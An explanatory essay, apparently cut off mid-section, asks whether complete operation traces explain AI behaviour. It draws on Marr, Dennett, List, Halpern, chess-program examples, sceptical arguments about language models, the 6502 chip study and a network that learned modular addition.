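# Can the behaviour of autonomous AI systems be fully explained by their low-level operations?

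## What a trace of operations contains, and what an explanation is for

An autonomous AI system is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that acts in its surroundings without a person directing each step. Examples include a driverless car and a software agent that writes and runs its own code. People sometimes describe such a system by listing its operations, such as the numbers it multiplied, the signals it passed on and the instructions it carried out. They also describe it in terms of goals and information, as when someone explains that a car braked because it had detected a pedestrian and its aim was to avoid a collision.

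Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a complete description of an AI system's operations would explain everything the system does. Some think it would, and that talk of the system's goals is only a convenient way of speaking. Others think some of the system's behaviour is explained at the level of goals and representations, however complete the description of its operations. The philosopher Christian List (2025) sets out both views in *Can AI systems have free will?* and defends the second.

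### What the record holds

An operation trace is a complete record of the low-level steps a system took in one run. Its contents are easiest to see in a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, because a network consists of many copies of one small part, the artificial neuron. The perceptron, which dates from 1958, is an early and simple kind of artificial neuron. As Creel describes it in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and returns 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

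Suppose a bank uses a single neuron to screen loan applicants. The first input is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, the second is 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, and an output of 1 means "approve". The weights are 0.6 and 0.7 and the threshold is 1. For an applicant with both a job and a repaid loan, the sum is

(0.6 × 1) + (0.7 × 1) = 1.3,

which is over 1, so the neuron's output is 1. For someone with a repaid loan but no job the sum is 0.7, and the output is 0. A trace of the first run would contain the two inputs, the two weights, the two products, the sum, the threshold and the output. There is nothing else to record, short of the electronics.

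Large networks repeat this on an enormous scale. Their neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron's output, called its activation, feeds neurons in later layers. Most modern neurons can output a range of values, whereas the perceptron outputs only 0 or 1. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the inputs are numbers that stand for fragments of text called tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to 359, 71 and 66291. After many layers of multiplication, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. A trace of one run would contain all of this, including billions of weights.

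Such a record can reveal things that the program's code cannot. In Creel's example, cosmic rays strike the electronics of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon and flip stored bits. The code has no mistake in it, so only someone who knows the state of the hardware and data in that run can find the error.

### What the record leaves out

The trace of the loan neuron does not show that it has anything to do with jobs or loans. If the two inputs came from a car's door sensor and seat-belt sensor, and an output of 1 let the engine start, every number could be the same. To learn that the first input represents employment, one must look at what the neuron connects to. Zednik (2019) argues more generally, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, that explaining why a system does what it does often means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned its behaviour and now performs it, rather than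 "looking inside" the system.

The trace also contains the weights, but not the reason a given weight is 0.6 rather than 0.2. In machine learning, no engineer picks that number. Developers choose the general architecture, a learning algorithm and a body of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Zednik retells a well-known story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted them well, but whoever collected the pictures had photographed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was sorting by weather. A trace might well show that pixels in the sky had driven the output, but it would not show why the sky differed between the pictures of friendly and enemy tanks.

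Creel gives a more realistic example. Courts in the United States have used software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending partly from their earlier arrests. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race than another for the same crimes, the estimates carry that bias. Inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it, because the bias entered during data collection.

Training is a computation too, so engineers could record it, and the longer record would show how each weight reached its value. But that record would start from the photographs or the arrest figures as given, so it would still omit the weather on the day the photographs were taken and the habits of the police who made the arrests.

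### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

Two schemes for sorting descriptions of a machine recur in this debate. The first comes from the vision neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

The highest level is the task, meaning what the device does and why it does that rather than something else. The register adds rather than multiplies because people have firm ideas about a proper bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or are paid for in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions define addition. The middle level is the algorithm, which requires a way of writing numbers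 and a procedure for combining them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry. The lowest level is the implementation, which in the register is wires and transistors. Other implementations are possible. A child with a pencil may follow the register's algorithm exactly, and two builders once made a machine that plays tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

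Marr held that the levels are only loosely connected, so one level can explain a fact that another cannot. The eye's physical mechanisms explain the afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Some bistable circuit in the brain must be involved, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing fits two different solid shapes.

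A neural network's trace does not fit neatly into Marr's scheme. An algorithm in Marr's sense operates on representations, symbols that stand for something. A trace contains every arithmetical step, but it does not show what the activations stand for. Creel separates the learning algorithm, which people write and understand, from the procedure the network ends up with, which they often do not understand. Keller and Eisenmann similarly write that engineers know a language model's hardware, matrix multiplications and training objective, but still fail to predict from these what the model can do.

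Marr sorted facts about a device, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, sorted the strategies an observer can use to predict it. He called these strategies stances, and a household thermostat illustrates all three. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of nature and the actual state of the parts to predict that a strip of two metals will bend as it cools until it touches a contact and closes a circuit. From the design stance, the observer ignores the metal and assumes that the device works as its makers intended, so the heating will come on below the set temperature. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the device as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, applies this stance to a thermostat set to 65 degrees. In his description, it closed the switch because it perceived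 that the room was colder than that, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would achieve this.

For a thermostat, the intentional stance adds little to the design stance. It is much more useful for a chess computer, which was Dennett's own example. He regarded the choice of stance as practical. One person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Each stance also misses some things. If dust has jammed the thermostat's contact, only the physical stance will predict that the house stays cold.

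### Four senses of "fully explained"

When someone asserts that the operations fully explain a system's behaviour, the assertion can mean at least four different things.

1. Anyone can derive every output. Given the inputs, the weights and the rules, a patient person or a second computer can work out each result. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls this property tractability, and points out that all technical systems have it, from the simplest to the most complex. An operation trace secures it more or less by definition.

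2. A person can understand how the output arises. Creel quotes a test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton: whether a human can "in reasonable time step through every calculation" behind a prediction. The loan neuron passes in seconds. With an image classifier of thousands of neurons, Creel observes, someone could follow every response through to the final label and still not see why the network got the picture right, or how much each neuron contributed.

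3. The explanation answers questions of the form "why this rather than that?" List, drawing on work by Tim Miller, holds that most why-questions have this shape. People ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction rather than stopping.

4. The explanation gives enough to judge fault. It lets someone decide whether a decision was justified, or who, if anyone, did wrong.

The gap between deriving a model's behaviour and understanding it is widest in large models. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, grant that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but they call that description useless, on its own, for explaining what the model does in a specific context. How far researchers can close the gap by finding intelligible parts inside a network is an empirical question, and the answer differs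 between networks.

Answering "Why this rather than that?" requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which a record of one run does not directly show. Finding out takes an intervention, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Setting the loan neuron's second input to 0 lowers the sum to 0.6, so the repaid loan made the difference between approval and refusal. Since a trace includes the weights, anyone who has it can rerun a large network with alterations in the same way. The hard part is knowing which of billions of numbers to alter, and what the alteration amounts to.

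Not everything that contributed to an outcome explains it well, either. List uses the notion of a difference-making cause, which is a state that meets two conditions. Without it the behaviour would not occur, and with it the behaviour would still occur in other, similar circumstances. He has human intentions in mind, but the thermostat also illustrates the idea. If the room was at 61.3 degrees when the heating came on, that exact temperature fails the first condition, because the heating would also have come on at 61.4. Being below 65 degrees meets both conditions.

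Which sense matters depends on who is asking. Zednik gives the example of a bank's automated loan assessor. The teller who types in the data needs to know the format for the date of birth. The official who decides on the loan needs to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. A regulator wants to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with bad debts, and an engineer correcting that association needs to know the variables inside the program. A full trace would overwhelm the teller with detail, and the regulator could not use it without a good deal of interpretation.

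### Cause, blame and liability

Judging fault requires some distinctions that ordinary speech blurs. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story, retold in *Hart on Responsibility*, about a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to a duty and the second to a cause.

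Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about, whether or not they were at fault. Blame adds a judgment of fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that nobody could have expected. The person caused the explosion, but their ignorance counts against blaming them. Young children can also cause harm without being appropriate targets of blame.

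In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) quantifies the distinction. He defines a contribution's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contribution. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters must switch before any remaining supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each has a degree of 1. Halpern defines blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what the agent knows or, in legal settings, ought to have known. He imagines ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, without knowing who has which. Only the marksman with the live bullets causes the death, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A perfect record of the bullets would show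 who caused the death, but it would not change anyone's degree of blame, because that depends on what the marksmen knew when they fired.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm, and it can exist without blame. RVCC's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that strict liability makes a party responsible for harm from certain activities or products even if that party took precautions. Roman law already allowed claims for damage by animals and for objects thrown from houses into the street, though the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability* traces the modern form to the industrial revolution.

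### Thin and thick agency

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts a broad notion of agency, here called "thin", with a narrow one, here called "thick". Thin agency is goal-directed behaviour. On the version Longin discusses, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, acts on them as well as reacting to them, and does so according to some goal or norm of its own, so a living cell counts as an agent. Thick agency, which Longin takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is acting for reasons, which requires the right beliefs and desires to cause the action in the right way.

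Longin concluded that every AI system has thin agency and none has thick. The claim about thin agency depends on accepting that a goal programmers gave a system counts as the system's own, which the inventors of that definition doubted. Whether any system has thick agency depends on what beliefs and desires are. Longin required mental states that arise within the system itself. List requires much less, defining a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about. On those definitions, he finds good reason to credit many AI systems with both.

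The choice matters more for blame than for causation. A system with thin agency or none can still cause a death. But blame requires capacities that young children and most machines lack, so anyone who thinks an AI system lacks them will look for fault among the people who built it, sold it or were supposed to monitor it.

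## The chess computer: can a complete trace leave out the reason for a move?

Few people think a chess program has feelings, and an engineer could record every step it takes. Its opponents still tend to explain its moves by what it is trying to achieve. Philosophers have used this example since the early 1970s to ask whether such explanations add anything to the record.

### What an opponent predicts

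To predict a chess computer's next move from the physical stance, someone would have to follow the energy of the keystrokes through the machine until it printed a reply. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor" but granted that it would work in principle. The design stance was little better, since by 1971 the best programs were too complex even for their designers to follow. A human opponent does best with the intentional stance, working out the strongest move and expecting the computer to make it.

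Such a forecast depends on the information and aims the player attributes to the computer. A player who cannot see four moves ahead should worry more about a deep trap if the computer has information about that weakness. The forecast will fail wherever the program plays badly, but it is still useful. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the method narrows the options even when it cannot pick out one move.

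Dennett cautiously concluded in 1971 that anyone who disliked calling the computer's stored information "beliefs" could use another word and make the same predictions. This does not show that a physicist with unlimited time would miss anything, but ten years later Dennett argued that such a physicist might.

### Martians and a chessboard made of dots

The argument answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. To them, people would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers. People would then seem to count as believers only to observers too limited to do the physics.

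Dennett replied with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who did not see this would have missed an objective fact. Similarly, to understand a car engine, one must realise that a variety of spark plugs will fit its sockets and work.

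In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits, but if the dots form alternating black and white blocks with a few stray dots, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. An operation trace corresponds to the dot-by-dot version, and a goal-level explanation is a candidate for the shorter one.

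Dennett's main example is a chess computer with nothing hidden inside it, built in the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway invented this game, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, and with any other number it is off. That rule is the entire physics of this world, and anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, keep their identity as they move across the grid. Gliders and similar shapes can in principle be combined into a general-purpose computer, which can play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate of about ten trillion cells for a machine containing such a computer. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

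An observer who knew only the rule could predict the next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realised that the dots were playing chess could work out White's best move from the position and predict which stream of gliders would come next. This second method takes far less calculation but is riskier, because the program may be weak at chess and stray debris may break the computer in mid-game.

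The first observer can use the rule to calculate everything that happens in this run and, by starting the grid in a slightly different state, in other runs too. But the rule gives no reason to sort a million such results into those in which White saves a rook and those in which White loses it. Complete low-level knowledge makes this pattern discoverable, though somebody still has to discover it. Dennett's argument is therefore consistent with deriving every output from the rule, but it counts against the idea that anyone who can derive the outputs already has the explanation.

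Dennett accepted that two observers might explain the same behaviour by different sets of beliefs and desires, and that both might make money betting on their predictions despite some errors. He held that there need then be no deeper fact about which set is the real one. In that case, a trace could fail to show the reason for a move because there was no single reason.

### The queen that comes out early

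Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program stated such a policy. Cummins (1986) took up the story in *Inexplicit Information* and asked what inside a machine could make the remark apt. Several quite different internal arrangements could make it so.

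One program might evaluate moves by its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will turn to the queen too early. Another program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents would exploit this until only the queen could protect its knights. Cummins comments that early queen moves are the opponent's goal in this case.

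A third program, unlike the one in Dennett's story, might contain an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early. Even then, Cummins resists saying that the machine believes it should. The machine stores the positions of the pieces and reasons from them, but it only carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching.

The designer's remark predicts all three programs about equally well against strong opponents, but changing the opponent or the program would reveal differences between them. Against a beginner who never contests the centre, the program with poor tactics would leave its queen on its starting square, while the program with the explicit instruction would still bring it out. Giving less weight to aggression would fix the first program but not the other two. A designer needs to know about these differences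 to repair the fault, though an opponent can ignore them.

They also matter for Zerilli's proposal that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified, even if it does not accurately describe how the system computes. Zerilli requires the explanation to track the system's behaviour. The remark about the queen tracks the behaviour of the program with poor tactics only while its opponents are good, and the remark includes no warning of that limit.

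### If the circuits suffice, what is left for the goal to do?

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Perhaps a chess computer's goals likewise predict its moves without causing them, and its circuits cause everything that happens inside it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed a similar worry about human minds, known as the exclusion argument. Applied to a chess computer, the argument has three steps.

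1. The state of the circuits at one moment is a sufficient cause of the signal that displays the move.
2. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two marksmen hitting the same victim at once.
3. So if the computer's goal is something distinct from the state of its circuits, there is nothing left for the goal to cause.

Kim aimed the argument at the popular view that mental states depend on physical states but are not identical with them. He thought beliefs and desires could still have causal powers if they reduced to the physical states that play their role. On that approach, a chess computer's aim of keeping its rook could cause its moves, but only because "aim" would be another name for certain operations, which a complete trace would already include.

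Not everyone accepts the second step. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that many philosophers would rather accept that an action can have two sufficient causes than deny that people reach for things because they want them. It quotes Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if such everyday claims are not literally true, "it's the end of the world". List instead distinguishes a cause that is sufficient for an action from a cause that makes the difference to it, and holds that we look for the second kind when we explain an action.

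### Two tests on one move

In 2009, List and Peter Menzies developed two conditions for a difference-making cause, which can serve as tests. List's example is a committee member who raises an arm to vote "yes". The intention to vote "yes" passes the first test because without it the arm would stay down. It passes the second because with it the arm would still go up if the circumstances were slightly different.

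The tests are easy to run on a computer. In *True Believers*, Dennett mentions a chess computer that will not take a knight because it would then lose its rook. A very simple program in that position might count only captured pieces, at 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, and look a few moves ahead. Taking the knight would gain 3 and then lose 5, scoring −2. A quiet pawn move would score 0, so the program would move the pawn. The table shows the effect of changing one thing while holding the rest fixed.

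| Change | Score for taking the knight | Score for the pawn move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 | Pawn move |
| Rook's value lowered to 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 0 | Takes the knight |
| Another piece blocks the attack on the rook | +3 | 0 | Takes the knight |
| Rook's value raised to 5.1 | 3 − 5.1 = −2.1 | 0 | Pawn move |
| Same program on a different chip | −2 | 0 | Pawn move |

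The proposed cause at the level of goals is that the program represents the capture as losing a rook and ranks that result below keeping its pieces. Lowering the rook's value removes the ranking, and the program then takes the knight. It also takes the knight if the attack is blocked, which removes the representation, so the proposed cause passes the first test. It passes the second test because the program still declines the knight when the representation and the ranking stay in place and something else changes, such as the chip.

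The exact microstate of the machine, meaning the charge on every transistor at the moment of choice, passes the second test because the same microstate would produce the same move again. It fails the first because the move did not depend on it. If the machine had not been in precisely that state, it would most likely have been in a slightly different one, with another reading on its internal clock, for example, and it would still have declined the knight. Someone can therefore accept the first step of the exclusion argument and still give the goal a role in explaining the move.

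List makes the same point using the idea of a control variable, a quantity whose changes systematically change something else. In the simple program, the value of the rook is a control variable for the choice. The program takes the knight if that value is below 3 and declines it if the value is above 3. Changing the charge on one transistor does not affect the choice in such a systematic way. List asks whether the control variables for any AI system's actions are always at the level of the algorithm, or sometimes at the level of what the system represents and aims at.

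The chess example also shows a limit of the tests. Explaining a move by a goal easily does better on them than explaining it by an exact microstate. But an engineer could propose a coarser low-level explanation, that the number in one memory location was lower than the number in another. For this program, that explanation passes both tests without mentioning goals. So the tests favour general states over very exact ones, but they do not by themselves favour goals over algorithms.

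The goal-level description also applies to other chess players. A program that stores its scores elsewhere, or a human, may decline the knight for the same reason, though no memory location is common to all of them. Kim could reply that this description is only a more general name for many different physical causes. He thought of causing as producing, and the circuits certainly produced the move in this run. But List's notion of causation better fits the question of why the program moved the pawn rather than taking the knight, because that question is about what the choice depended on.

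The same tests give different results for the rook and the queen. In the program with poor tactics for the centre, no state amounts to a belief about bringing the queen out, so there is nothing to remove or hold fixed. A goal can therefore predict behaviour well without causing it. Dennett would probably have disagreed. He held that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right kind has also found a causal power, which can be tested by varying things. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a crowd far more because of what passers-by take it to mean than because of the colour of its lettering, so it would work better in New York than in Tokyo. That example passes List's tests, but the queen suggests that one has to vary things before concluding that a predictive pattern is a cause.

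### Is explanatory success evidence of agency, or all there is to it?

According to *True Believers*, to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. Critics objected that this makes belief depend on the observer. Dennett answered that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

List treats the success of the intentional stance, and above all the need for it, as evidence that a system is an agent, just as physicists take the success of explanations that appeal to gravity as evidence that gravity exists. He also compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but doesn't give them the ability. On his view, someone could predict a system's behaviour well by assuming it had goals and still be wrong that it had any. When Dennett treats predictive success as the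 definition of agency, he leaves much less room for that mistake.

List uses this method to decide when an AI system would have free will. He sets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

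List argues that even a deterministic program can meet the second condition, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the exact state of every logic gate, only one continuation is possible. A description in terms of goals and information is coarser, so many different gate-level states can fit it, and some of those may lead to one action and some to another. At that level, the program can have more than one action open to it.

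List nevertheless denies that the chess computer has free will. One can describe it, without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns a next position to every board position. He finds this description just as adequate as the one in terms of choice, so he thinks we would credit the machine with more than it has if we said it had free will.

His own footnote raises a difficulty. If the only way to state the rule is "play the move with the highest score", the description may still involve choosing. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write the rule out as a table. Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only manageable way to predict the best programs. List and Dennett reach different verdicts on the same kind of machine largely because List accepts an explanation that exists in principle, while Dennett wanted one an observer could use.

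List holds that moral responsibility requires both free will in his sense and a capacity for moral thinking, which most animals lack even though some plausibly meet all three conditions for free will.

### Borrowed goals

John Searle objected that a machine's goals are not its own. In his best-known argument, the Chinese Room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his view, a machine's symbols have meaning only because people give them meaning, and its goals come from people in the same way.

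Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a position that they themselves question. On this view, an encyclopedia contains information only because people wrote it for people to use, and an encyclopedia stored in a computer that answers questions is still a tool. A chess computer seems more independent because it has the goal of defeating its opponent, and perhaps of tricking them, but that goal is also "artificial, derived".

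The main example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters an internal state that its makers take to mean it has received a genuine quarter. The owners then ship it to Panama. For some years, such machines could not distinguish Panama's quarter-balboa from a quarter. The same state now signals a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed. A complete trace of its operations would therefore look the same in both countries, and would not show which coin the machine was supposed to detect or which of its acceptances were mistakes.

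This is a real gap in the trace, but it weakens goal-level explanation less than it may appear to, because a goal can affect behaviour wherever it came from. A programmer typed in the value of the rook, and changing that value still changes the move. Searle's point is a stronger objection to calling the goal the machine's own, which matters to anyone who wants to blame the machine or treat it as an agent in the thick sense.

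Dependence on outsiders also comes in degrees. Dennett observed that a simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank if connected to different equipment. If engineers gave it an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be hard to think of any job it could do except heating a room. A traditional chess program is closer to the simple thermostat. It takes in moves and puts out moves, and it would run in exactly the same way if they stood for something other than chess.

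### "It only predicts text"

Sceptics about language models often argue that a model is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting the next token. A short online essay, *Making the “stance” explicit*, separates two claims in the remark that the chatbot model GPT is "just a text predictor". Developers did train it to predict text, so the remark is right from the design stance. The word "just" adds the claim that no other description is worth having, which needs a separate argument. The essay also warns against the opposite error of assuming that a system trained to earn reward must have reward as its goal.

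Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine the sceptical arguments in detail. Some of these start from failures: if a model solves a problem but fails when the wording changes slightly, perhaps it never had the ability it seemed to have. Grzankowski and colleagues consider this inference fair but think people draw it too quickly. For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words as tokens rather than letters, so the mistake was more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

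People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the story is about Noah. Models have made a comparable mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave it when the riddle was changed to say that the mother was dead.

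Other sceptical arguments, such as the claim that a model only predicts text, start from how the model was trained or how it works inside. Grzankowski and colleagues say that this claim must meet two conditions to succeed. The first is that accepting this explanation of the model's behaviour means rejecting an explanation in terms of beliefs. Most people think that a description of someone's neurons and a description of their beliefs can both be true. A sceptic who denies this for language models must either deny it for humans too or explain the difference. Searle's distinction between original and borrowed meaning is one attempt to explain it.

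Training a system to predict text does not rule out reasoning. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a text prediction task and a small exercise in logic.

The second condition is that the sceptical explanation is the better one. It is simpler, since it leaves out beliefs, but it fits any output. Suppose a model reads a story in which someone hides an object while another person is out of the room, and is then asked where that person will look for it. A model that answers correctly might be keeping track of what people believe, or it might be matching familiar wording. These two hypotheses predict different results on new stories. The sceptical explanation, "It multiplies matrices", is compatible with both, so it does not predict which results will occur. Similarly, the rule of the Game of Life is true of every configuration and does not indicate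 which ones play chess.

Other sceptics argue that a model cannot have mental states because of how it was trained. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text cannot be based on any idea of a reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write, especially when later training rewards it for answers that people prefer. Whether a given model has done so is an empirical question that its training objective does not settle.

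Some of the sceptics' arguments still hold. When a model generates text saying that it is in pain or enjoying a conversation, its training on human descriptions of such experiences plausibly explains that text completely, without any appeal to consciousness. Grzankowski and colleagues advise similar caution about moral agency. They also accept that widespread failures on altered problems could be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

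On the other side, they defend what they call modest inflationism, the view that people may provisionally credit language models with beliefs, desires and knowledge, as long as these states are understood in an undemanding way. A belief, for example, could be an internal state that represents something as true and plays the usual part in guiding behaviour. They admit that this may be a poor theory of human belief, which may involve much more, but reply that it still picks out a simpler kind of mental state that a model can really have.

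How much we concede here depends on how strictly we define belief. People tend to feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a language model may have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues note that on an account as permissive as Dennett's, even a chess computer may qualify as a believer.

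## A video-game chip and an adding network: machines whose every part is known

Nobody credits a video-game chip or a network that can only add two numbers with beliefs, so we can ask what it takes to explain these machines without first settling what a belief is. Researchers have a complete record of both machines and can alter any part of either. The question is whether this is enough to explain the machines' behaviour.

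### Three games on 3,510 transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording took a chip that engineers already understood and studied it as if it were a brain. The Apple I used this chip, the MOS 6502, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, are connected. That team's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. It is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, though Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game, without player input.

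Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the contents of two registers, which are small stores, to a circuit that adds them. That circuit consists of one-bit adders, each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation.

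Jonas and Kording first disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to call any of these 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". They belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and the finding would probably not carry over to other games.

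The causal claim is still true, because disabling any one of those transistors prevents Donkey Kong from starting. An intervention can therefore identify a part that the behaviour depends on and still leave the researcher with almost no idea what that part does.

Methods based on correlations did worse. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one.

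A few results were correct. Granger causality, a technique that checks whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But it also wrongly indicated traffic between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another technique reduced the 3,510 signals to six. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched its switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they explain little about how it fetches, decodes and adds.

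### What the engineers have that the methods missed

Facts about transistors can explain a chip, since engineers understand the 6502 and their account is about those same transistors. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, writing that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor but would not do so with their current approaches. Researchers who knew that the chip contains adders could have searched for one. They would also have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of starting a whole game.

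Better interventions do help. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) followed up the chip study with a very small neural network that plays Space Invaders. It averages 337 points, against 148 for random play. Removing its parts one at a time gave results that made little sense. Removing neuron 0 and its eleven connections barely changed the score, yet cutting one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other. A plausible reason is that a neuron without its loop keeps sending signals, but the wrong ones, whereas a missing neuron sends none.

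Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many different combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, which is the average change in score that the part made. Neuron 0 was the most important in the network by this measure. This corrects the mistake, but ranking the parts does not explain what neuron 0 computes.

Some neuroscientists thought the comparison with brains unfair from the start. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski objects that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, so it can run any number of programs, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". This separation also limits what the engineers' account can explain. Someone could understand every gate in the 6502 and not know why the gorilla in Donkey Kong throws barrels, because the answer is in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory.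 A trained neural network is more like a brain in this respect, since what it has learned is in its weights.

The chip is fully explained in the sense that anyone with the simulator can derive every output. No person could step through 3,510 transistors in a reasonable time, but engineers understand how the outputs arise because they can work through the chip one level at a time. They can also explain why a damaged chip gives one sum rather than another. To explain why one thing happens in a game rather than another, they also need the program. Nobody has any reason to ask whether the chip is at fault.

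### Addition on a circle

No engineer wrote the procedure inside the adding network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 and 20 make 120, so the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the others. Much later it got nearly all the others right, so by then it had a general method.

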